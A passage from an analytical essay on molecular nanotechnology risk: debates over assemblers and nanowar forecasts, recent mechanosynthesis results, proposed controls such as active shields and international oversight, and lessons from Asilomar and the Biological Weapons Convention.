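Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He wrote on July 12 that nanotechnology might not be fully automated at first, and that anything more complicated than raw diamond might need a team of engineers to build it painstakingly and watch for errors. He guessed that the first materials would cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram and that prices would fall tenfold every year or so. He called this "much more gradual" than waking up to find that everything costs a dollar a kilo, and said it was probably good. Hanson said this was already one of the popular views among the nanotechnology people at the US National Science Foundation.

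His figures imply that a material starting at $1,000 a gram, with its price falling tenfold each year, would reach a dollar a kilo (a tenth of a cent per gram) in six years, and one starting at $1 million a gram would take nine. Less than a year earlier, he had expected attack machines within three months of nanotechnology's arrival. Six to nine years is still little time to negotiate a treaty, but it is enough for other countries to notice and begin their own programs.

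He then fell back on a narrower claim. He wrote that even automated production of plain diamond would give a country better fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would soon follow. In his view, the situation would look much worse if the technology came within five years, with no code ready for a brute-force AI, or if governments classified the new computers as military equipment and kept them from AI researchers.

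Robert Bradbury disputed nearly every step. He noted that the United States already had the best fighter jets and seldom used them, and argued that diamond missiles would shoot down diamond jets. A country that wanted more nuclear weapons would still need raw uranium or plutonium, and he asked whether it could hide them from inspectors and satellites. Bradbury put other countries two to ten years behind the United States in nanotechnology. He also doubted the starting prices, arguing that nobody would pay a million dollars for a tiny computer when a room full of ordinary ones could do the same work. He agreed that a shortage of designs would hold the technology back for quite some time. Eight years after *Nanosystems*, nobody had published an atom-by-atom design for a nanocomputer.

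Bradbury's answer depends on the leading country being one he trusted, and someone in Beijing or Moscow might have found it less reassuring. But the argument had moved a long way from the sterilized Earth of Yudkowsky's plan. Earlier arms races also produced better jets and more warheads, and ordinary diplomacy has had some success with those. Yudkowsky had conceded that nanotechnology would arrive gradually in the economy but still believed states would use it in war, so his case now relied on the slow, half-finished stage being dangerous enough by itself.

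### Whether assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley thought nobody could build an assembler. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of federal spending on nanotechnology. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need to hold every atom involved in a reaction to control it, but its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

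Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three others in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler said that no proposal of his had such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions, and since atoms do stick to their neighbors, the rest of each molecule would hold its atoms in place. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers, so assemblers could too.

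Smalley replied that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. He asked Drexler to describe any dry equivalent he had in mind, which Smalley said would belong to an area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler described a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would replace the liquids and random motion of a flask. He expected millions of reactions per second at each site, with the reliability of a computer switch, and cited the calculations in *Nanosystems*.

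This did not satisfy Smalley, who said Drexler had stopped discussing real chemistry. He granted that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would be the wrong one most of the time. Only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, he said. He closed by accusing Drexler and the people around him of scaring children.

Both men also had policy concerns. Smalley feared that talk of runaway machines would turn the public against research funding, while Drexler thought that a country that declined to develop molecular manufacturing would be disarming unilaterally. They had almost no experiments to argue over, but their disagreement had narrowed to how many reactions work when a machine controls only the positions of the molecules, which could be tested in a laboratory.

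Drexler and Phoenix made the safety case for nanofactories in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004). They argued that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway one requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction", although he added that no physical law forbids it. He said he had waited too long to describe a bulky desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He still saw a danger in what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition.

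This addresses the fear of an accident but does little to settle the question of speed, because Hanson's last scenario requires only a factory that copies itself, wherever it is.

In December 2003, two days after the magazine published the letters, a new federal law called for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council published the study as *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of the US nanotechnology program. In self-assembly, molecules settle into a structure through their own random motion, much as ice crystals form. The committee found that industry already used it to make materials and simple devices. But the process cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts, and past some level of complexity hardly any products come out right.

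The committee also considered the more ambitious systems that Drexler proposed. It found that his arguments used accepted science but nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas, and it compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket. Tsiolkovsky was right about rockets, but he published more than fifty years before the first satellite. The committee concluded that speeds, error rates and the range of possible reactions "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" and recommended funding experiments. The Foresight Institute welcomed the report in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, calling it quite good compared with earlier reports from Washington.

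### What laboratories can build in 2026

Some of those experiments now exist. The most advanced come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The company practices what Drexler called mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by moving molecules into position.

Their instrument is an upside-down version of a scanning tunneling microscope, which ordinarily moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current. In the Ottawa version, the moving part is a flat-ended silicon chip, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the surface beneath it. Each molecule has three legs, a cage-shaped body, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under a protective iodine atom. The molecules are used both to make images of the chip and to deliver carbon to it.

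To place carbon, the researchers start with a chip whose hydrogen coating keeps the silicon from reacting, and knock off two hydrogen atoms at the chosen spot. They strip the iodine from one of the standing molecules, line it up with the bare spot and switch off the voltage. Then they bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, going 50 trillionths of a meter deeper and making a new image on each attempt. When an attempt succeeds, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, tears loose from its molecule as the surfaces separate, and settles onto the chip. The researchers check the result with a fresh molecule. They do all of this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

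In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed a pair of carbon atoms correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. Adding a second pair beside the first worked 97 percent of the time. Stacking a new pair on an existing one to make a four-carbon chain worked 92 percent of the time for the first chain and 84 percent for the chain next to it. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms.

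Multiplying the four success rates gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-carbon structure of two chains without a mistake. At 97 percent per step, the best of the four rates, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about 5 percent of the time. Drexler's self-copying machine would have needed up to 150 million atoms, roughly eight million times as many as the X contains. He expected each step to be as reliable as a computer switch, at a rate of a million steps per second. Researchers who make an image after every attempt are very far from both.

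In a second experiment, the results depended heavily on the choice of tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, the same molecule added carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The carbon's bonds to the tool and to the surface were almost equally strong, so either could break. The researchers then replaced a single germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened the tool's bond. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero, which liquid nitrogen can provide. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent. Blue and colleagues used the tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and sometimes to pick up a stray atom left behind by an earlier step.

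Clark was right that every carbon atom is like every other, but in these experiments the same motion gave different products until the chemists prepared the surface or redesigned the tool. Smalley was wrong that controlled reactions of this kind need something like an enzyme in a liquid. But he also said the list of reactions that work would be very short, and more than twenty years later it is. The Ottawa team can add pairs of carbon atoms, remove silicon atoms and remove hydrogen, but it has built no moving parts. Its tools come from ordinary chemistry in flasks, so nothing in the apparatus makes any part of another apparatus.

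DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, builds larger structures by self-assembly. Chemists mix a long strand of DNA with many short strands that pin parts of it together, and the long strand folds into a planned shape. One test tube can yield billions of copies, far more than any scanning probe could make. Researchers can use the shapes as scaffolds that hold other molecules at chosen distances. The folding itself can't produce diamond, metal or a silicon chip, and the structures are soft and usually need salty water to form.

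Protein design has advanced further with the help of AI. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and AI programs now propose proteins with shapes that evolution never produced, including some that grip a chosen target or fit together into cages. In 1986, Drexler expected engineers to begin with parts like these. Making them still requires the ribosomes of living cells or machinery taken from cells, and Smalley's objection about water applies to the products. This progress supports Fabulich's guess that automated design would be the development to wait for, but it also makes his reassurance weaker than it was in 2000. He expected gradual change because engineers would have assemblers but no way to automate their use. The better AI becomes at design, the shorter that stage is likely to be if assemblers ever arrive.

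### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Expected date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, in *Wired*, in 1993: devices of molecular size | Around 2015 | Missed |
| A forecast that Bradbury cited in 2000: diamond assembly | By 2010 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: arrival of nanotechnology | 95 percent between 2002 and 2020 | Has not arrived |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanowar | Before 2015, and 2003 at the earliest | Has not happened |
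| Fabulich, 2000: gradual change until AI can do the designing | No date | Consistent so far, but no assembler exists to test it |

Drexler's 1993 forecast, kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions, was about computing hardware. It extended trends in miniaturization to about 2015, when a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. Yudkowsky based his estimate on a later forecast of Drexler's, so their misses are not independent evidence that experts in general were too optimistic. They do show that the dates the list took from the technology's leading advocate were too early.

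Yudkowsky had given a miss this large at most a 5 percent chance, but one such miss would be forgivable. His forecast also assumed a steady pace of work, and the pace may have fallen. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that the technology was impossible was holding back American progress. This might excuse Yudkowsky's date as a prediction, but not as a deadline, because a deadline for the whole world has to allow for the possibility that people will work on something else.

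The satirical essay *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* jokes about the missed dates, then calculates that a 1-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving 10⁵² future lives justifies spending $3 quadrillion on friendly AI. This is a fair criticism of people who multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, but Yudkowsky was not doing that in 1999. He thought destruction was more likely than not, and his conclusion would have been reasonable if that probability had been right.

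If he had met his 2010 target, he would have rushed a superintelligence, with whatever risks the rush added, to escape a weapon that still does not exist in 2026. That is a strong reason not to plan around a single forecast date, but much weaker evidence about his other premises. His chance of a nanowar before 2015 was the chance that nanotechnology would arrive in time, multiplied by the chance that states would then use it in war. Because nanotechnology did not arrive, the chance that states would use it in war remains as uncertain as it was in 2000.

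The years without a nanotechnology disaster don't show that human oversight works, because it hasn't been tested. No inspector has had to find a hidden assembler, no government has had to decide whether to share one, and no safety rule has had a working replicator to restrain. The chemistry was hard and few people were paid to work on it, which is enough to explain the delay. The slow early stage has at least been public, and the Ottawa company has published its success rates step by step. Gubrud expected a long and expensive effort of about this kind, with the worst danger coming only afterward.

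## Proposals for controlling nanotechnology through human institutions

People who rejected Yudkowsky's race to build a superintelligence still had to explain how ordinary institutions would prevent an accident, an attack or a nanowar. Many of them gave their reasons in 2000, when they replied to Bill Joy's call for relinquishment.

### Giving up the research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and he feared that the new technologies would require neither. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Their products could also copy themselves, and companies were developing the technologies for profit.

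Joy wanted people to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. As he explained it, such weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to copy, so the country was safer not creating them. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy in calling for a moratorium.

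Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity, but a laboratory working on a forbidden replicator might look much like one working on a medicine. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. The biological weapons treaty was also a weaker model than he suggested. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that large-scale violations had begun "even before the ink was dry".

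In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler considered and rejected a verified worldwide ban on nanotechnology. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or economic benefits, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors could never be sure that every laboratory was far from a breakthrough. He thought a ban in the democracies alone would give the lead to a more repressive state.

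Max More made a similar argument in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He rated the chances of worldwide relinquishment as "practically zero", because six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, medicine and military power. He added that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

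More then admitted that his own side had the same difficulty. He wrote that people could pursue safer designs, ethical guidelines and oversight "only piecemeal, not universally", since less cautious developers would refuse even modest limits. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to gain the knowledge to defend themselves. He wanted better nanotechnological defenses, quicker ways to decode and disable engineered germs, and more thought about how to limit a runaway AI.

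More gave this conclusion too little support. Faster research protects an open society only if it produces defenses at least as quickly as weapons, and if hostile groups can't simply copy the results. In Joy's example of biological weapons, the leader's own research might have armed its enemies. More also said that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he would not necessarily think it the most ethical choice, because he valued progress and the unrestricted search for knowledge as well.

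Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, took a position between them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that banning a whole field would drive the work underground and give the least responsible people a monopoly on it. He favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up only particular dangerous things, such as machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. More accepted this as a way of reducing accidents.

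### Limits built into the machines

Engineers had already proposed several ways to keep a self-copying machine from spreading out of control. Drexler suggested that a replicator could be designed to need a synthetic "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that an escaped machine would stop for lack of it. A counter could also limit how many times a replicator copied itself, and error-correcting instructions could keep it from evolving.

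In Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, a central computer transmits each step to many simple machines, which store no instructions themselves and can do nothing if they lose the signal. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes. But when a cell divides, each new cell gets a nucleus with a complete set of instructions, whereas a machine built to Merkle's design would have only a receiver. Kurzweil thought this was one way nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology.

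The best-known attempt to turn such ideas into rules came from the Foresight Institute, which brought twelve people to Monterey, California, in February 1999, including Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson and Neil Jacobstein, who edited the later versions. Under the June 2000 version of the guidelines, nobody should build an artificial replicator that can copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers should encrypt a machine's instructions so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan, and replicating systems should leave records that investigators can trace. Where possible, only people who have agreed to the rules should have access to development tools, but almost anyone could have the finished products.

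The drafters followed the precedent of the rules biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. At first they relied mainly on professional ethics, legal liability and cheaper insurance for companies that complied. They thought later versions might add laboratory certification, surprise inspections and stiff penalties. They endorsed no treaty and warned that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who evaded it.

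Zyvex, the company whose success Yudkowsky had feared, became the first corporate supporter of the guidelines. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, its president, James Von Ehr, said that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should require a pledge to follow the guidelines before funding advanced work. The guidelines also influenced a bill in the US House of Representatives, which in May 2003 called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, including encryption and defensive technologies. The final law replaced this with a narrower study of molecular self-assembly.

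These controls are most convincing against accidents. A designer who wants a safe machine can combine several of them, so that an accident would happen only if they all failed by chance. The controls are much weaker against misuse, since a skilled attacker could build a machine without them. Jacobstein acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and concluded that society might also need monitoring and an "immune system" to disable what such people made.

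Drexler proposed a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair. Users could run any experiment and take out the information, but trying to open the device would set off a tiny charge that burned the contents. Other people could then make the approved designs with assemblers limited to those products. If most scientists and companies had what they needed, fewer might have a reason to develop their own assemblers. Drexler saw this as a way to gain time, because the desire for power would remain.

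| Control | Accident | Misuse by a small group | Nanowar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a scarce ingredient | Strong | Weak, since an attacker can design around it | None |
| Broadcast architecture | Strong | Some help while the transmitter is secure | None, since a government can run its own transmitter |
| Sealed laboratories | Strong | Some help, by reducing the demand for unrestricted assemblers | None |
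| Foresight guidelines | Strong if developers comply | Some help, through restricted access and traceable machines | Little, with no treaty behind them |
| Active shields | Strong if already in place | Possibly strong | Doubtful between equal powers |

Only the last proposal in the table addresses nanowar. A military factory could follow every design rule and still produce missiles, because missiles don't need to copy themselves. Drexler and Phoenix argue that manufacturers have no use for free-roaming replicators. If so, there is less reason to build gray goo, but states still have all their reasons to build weapons.

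### Active shields

Drexler expected the safeguards to fail eventually, because somebody would build a dangerous replicator on purpose. For the long term, he proposed an active shield, a system of nanomachines spread through the environment to find and destroy such replicators, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He wrote that ordinary engineering only has to cope with nature or clumsy users, but a shield also has to cope with whatever intelligent opponents can design.

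Drexler also saw that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". The shields would require assemblers too, so the threat would be possible before the defense was. He proposed that a "leading force", preferably the democracies acting together, build assemblers first and contain them while it developed the shields.

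Most of the development would take place in sealed laboratories. Engineers, hobbyists and computer programs would design attacking and defending machines, set them against each other in miniature battles, and improve whichever side lost. The best shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler expected automated engineering systems to do much of this work. He reasoned that if they ran a million times faster than human engineers, the defenders would make a million years' worth of engineering progress in one year.

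Drexler's argument for human control was the leading one, and it depended on very powerful AI. He did not think the AI needed to resemble a person. In one design he described, many simple, narrowly specialized programs would sell services to one another. A system that designed only machines would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however fast it worked. But Drexler's plan would fail without something close to a superintelligence, so his supporters also had a reason to want advanced AI before dangerous assemblers.

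The million-year figure is also too generous, because engineers have to test materials as well as think about them. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) makes this point about superhuman AI in general. Nielsen argues that science depends on many facts that people must observe, sometimes over long periods, and that although more intelligence would remove many delays, new ones would appear. Tiny laboratories might run experiments quickly, but a trial of how a shield affects an ecosystem would still take as long as the ecosystem takes to respond.

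Yudkowsky called shields "a pipe dream" because he expected replicators designed as weapons to beat them every time. He gave little argument for this in his messages on the subject. The best reasons to expect it come from Drexler's own account, in which the attacker has the simpler machine and a head start.

Drexler replied that attackers always seem to have these advantages and often lose anyway. Bacteria have been attacking larger organisms for about a billion years without wiping them out. The defender fights on prepared ground, with stored resources and allies nearby, and can start fighting before the attacker has built up its numbers. He saw no reason why assemblers would permanently favor attack.

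A simple calculation suggests that a shield against replicators can miss many of them and still work. If in each cycle every machine copies itself once and the shield then destroys a fraction *f* of them all, the number of machines changes by a factor of 2(1 − *f*) per cycle, so it falls whenever *f* is greater than one half. With Drexler's cycle of a thousand seconds, a shield that destroyed 60 percent each time would reduce a billion machines to one in about 26 hours. If it destroyed only 40 percent, a single machine would become a billion in about 32 hours.

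Missile defense leaves much less room for failure, because each warhead that gets through destroys its target. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defenses might let through only a few percent of missiles but that a complete national umbrella was "nonsense". The comparison counts against shields in a war between states, because a military power would not have to release a few replicators and wait for them to multiply. Its factories could make weapons in bulk and launch them all at once. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for war between states, which was the case that worried him most.

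Drexler largely conceded this case. He wrote that nobody could easily say who would win an open-ended arms race if both sides had assemblers. His shields only had to defend against what people could build in secret, because he assumed the leading force would already have used its temporary military advantage to keep any opponent from catching up. This was a large assumption, because Yudkowsky thought the first country to get nanotechnology might conquer the world, and Drexler's plan required that country to acquire nearly as much power and use it with restraint. Gubrud doubted that any country would have such a lead.

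For rivals who remained roughly equal, Drexler suggested shields that neither side controlled. A defense in space might fire automatically on any mass launch of missiles, no matter who launched them, and inspectors from every country could examine its design. It would protect both sides without threatening either. Each government would still have to trust that nobody had hidden a way to switch the system off.

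Joy thought that even a working shield would be extremely dangerous because, like an immune system in autoimmune disease, it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. Jacobstein accepted that skilled attackers might turn a shield against itself, but he replied that human immune systems have the same defect and are still very useful. He recommended several independent layers of protection. An autoimmune disease kills only the patient who has it, so the comparison is less reassuring for a shield that covers the whole planet.

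### Who would run the controls

Shields and guidelines both leave open who would have authority over them. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder thought that authority had to be international, and they founded a small organization, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, to argue for this. In October 2003 Treder called for a special administrative system for molecular manufacturing in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). "We don't need it today," he said, but it would take time to create and the technology might arrive first.

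Treder later listed the Center's aims, which included preventing an arms race, preventing any nation, bloc or company from gaining a monopoly, and sharing the benefits widely. The first two aims conflict, because the surest way to prevent an arms race is for only one party to have the technology, which would give that party a monopoly. An international administration is meant to prevent both by giving control to a body that no single country owns.

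A nanotechnology authority would need to guard dangerous tools, license commercial uses and spread useful designs. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, observed that people expect merchants to be honest, police officers to be honorable and librarians to be informative. An organization that defends against loss may use force and deception, which would be intolerable in one that trades or shares knowledge. A single set of ethical standards would therefore probably not suit all three jobs.

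The closest historical precedent is discouraging. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American officials proposed placing the most dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and a nuclear arms race followed. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the American negotiator Bernard Baruch had burdened the plan with sanctions, but that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Controls on nanotechnology would be harder to administer because inspectors would have no material like uranium to look for.

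Peterson and her colleague Mark Miller, who had both attended the Monterey workshop, distrusted a central authority for another reason. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, they and Duettmann accept that detecting a hostile project would take about as much monitoring as a surveillance state, because the work could be done in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. But they think governments would abuse such monitoring. If everyone could watch everyone, as the writer David Brin has proposed, abuses would be easier to catch but nobody would have any privacy.

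They prefer a network of automatic monitors with no single owner. Each monitor would reveal information to people only if it detected something on a list agreed in advance. A later chapter from the same circle, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, explains the idea with a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag's contents. The monitors would also watch one another and act together to shut down any that misbehaved.

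Something similar has been tried once, on a small scale. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, developed ThinThread, a system that collected communications but kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later adopted a system without those protections. This suggests that such systems may be technically feasible but that governments may not want them.

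Peterson and colleagues' network would have to run on secure computers, but they describe the world's existing software as insecure at its foundations. Engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure software since the 1960s and 1970s, but few companies will pay to rebuild everything. This insecurity makes it harder to accept Kurzweil's view that society's success against computer viruses was an encouraging test case. Peterson and colleagues think the present system survives only because the most capable attackers have not yet made serious use of their capabilities.

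The other obstacle is deployment. If every power switched on a shared defense at the same time, all would be safer. But designs good enough for a defense would also help a country that wanted to strike first, and each country would know that its rivals were close to finishing. The authors write that they "see no simple answer to this challenge". In the later chapter they admit to a "great fear" that an active shield would itself be a permanent military takeover.

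### The problem of reaching everyone

Every proposal so far has trouble controlling actors outside its reach. Bostrom generalized this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing how to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

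Bostrom hypothesized that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy a great deal if they could. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

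Two of his examples closely match misuse and nanowar. In one, anyone can make a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb from common materials. In the other, powerful states can attack first without fearing retaliation. He thought the first would require extremely effective preventive policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone, and the second would require effective global governance.

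Even if each actor is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the combined risk can be high when there are many of them. Suppose that 100 laboratories, companies or governments each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent, in one year and about 63 percent over ten years. With a thousand actors, it would reach 63 percent in the first year.

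This result changes if there is a shared chokepoint, something that every actor needs and only a few suppliers provide, because a control in one place then affects every actor.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actors, no shared control | 9.5% | 63% |
| Every actor halves its own risk | 4.9% | 39% |
| A perfect chokepoint covers 90 actors and misses 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
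| A chokepoint covers all 100 and stops 99% of catastrophes | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| The same chokepoint, but a way around it spreads after five years | 0.1%, then 9.5% | 40% |

One good control that covers most actors reduces risk more than persuading every actor to be twice as careful. But coverage has to be nearly complete, because the ten actors outside the chokepoint in the third row account for all of the remaining risk. And because everyone depends on the same control, a single discovery can defeat it for everyone.

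The chokepoint for nuclear weapons is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but Jacobstein pointed out that mature nanotechnology could use carbon, which is everywhere. A synthetic vitamin or a central transmitter would create an artificial chokepoint, but only for people who used the approved machines. The early tools might be a better chokepoint. The Ottawa experiments depend on specially made molecules and on microscopes that work in a vacuum near absolute zero, and few laboratories have both. Governments would have to use this chokepoint early, because it would disappear once machines could make the tools. An active shield would act as a shared control after release, since it would stop dangerous machines regardless of who had released them.

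The calculation assumes that all the actors are equally dangerous, but real ones are not. One reckless group with a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would add about as much risk as the hundred careful ones together. If most of the danger comes from a few such groups, police and intelligence agencies could remove much of it without watching everyone, provided they can recognize those groups in time.

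Critics of Bostrom's remedies worry more about the authority that would apply them. The Foresight Institute chapter argues that a world government would attract the people who most want power, and that others would try to capture even a good one. Countries that saw it coming might attack to prevent it. The chapter also cites Hanson's warning that when one body controls the world, its suicide can quickly destroy civilization. In the example, a single authority with a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would be better than the uncontrolled hundred but far worse than a good chokepoint.

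The Foresight Institute chapter suggests that if 99 percent of people keep to voluntary limits, civilization can deal with the other 1 percent. This seems to contradict the drafters of the guidelines, who thought that even a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would fail. The difference is that people who obey a ban stop their research and may have no defense against those who don't, while people who keep to voluntary limits continue to work on defenses. The argument is sound where a defense is possible, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that can't be stopped once someone has used it.

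Nielsen makes the same distinction. He uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap procedure that a small group could use to cause a catastrophe. Whether a procedure counts as one depends partly on what society has already built, since a germ that would devastate one population may do little harm to an immune one. But he thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes that no defense can handle, in which case the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to them. He considers some form of gray goo a plausible example, and thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin eventually under present institutions.

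Nielsen also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This describes incremental oversight well, and the same arithmetic applies. If each decision has a 99.9 percent chance of being right and a single error is fatal, the chance of getting a thousand right is 37 percent. The odds are much better if most errors are survivable and people correct them before the next one. Gray goo from a machine without safeguards might allow no second attempt, but a small leak from a well-designed factory would allow one.

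## What fifty years of biotechnology oversight show

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so there has been none to regulate, but scientists and governments have been making rules for genetic engineering since the 1970s. Although More called genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" beside nanotechnology and AI in 2000, its history is still the best evidence of how human oversight performs. In one case researchers policed themselves successfully, and in another a superpower broke a treaty almost as soon as it had signed it.

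### Asilomar and the laboratory rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a common laboratory bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out, and he shelved the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

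In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and postponing the most dangerous experiments. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others were biological, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

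The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed a bacterium that needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut. The strain was safe but grew so poorly that many researchers disliked using it. Drexler proposed a similar safeguard for replicators a decade later.

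The guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that money. Companies followed them voluntarily. Tests soon suggested that the standard laboratory strains survived poorly in people and that adding foreign genes was unlikely to make them cause epidemics. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978 and within a few years had exempted most routine experiments. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the kinds of work that worried the people at Asilomar.

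The episode is a strong example of incremental oversight, because the rules began strict and loosened as evidence came in. But the hazard turned out to be small, so we can't tell from it whether the same methods would have contained a large one. The organizers had also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human beings off the agenda, and serious violations later occurred in both areas.

### A treaty without inspectors

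The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty has no inspection system. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. In the early 1970s it also set up Biopreparat, which appeared to make medicines and vaccines but secretly worked on weapons. The whole Soviet program came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them.

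American officials suspected the truth within a year, but they had no right to enter the plant. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Without inspections, governments that kept their word could not prove it either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American renunciation that Joy took as his model therefore did little to reassure the rival it was meant to influence.

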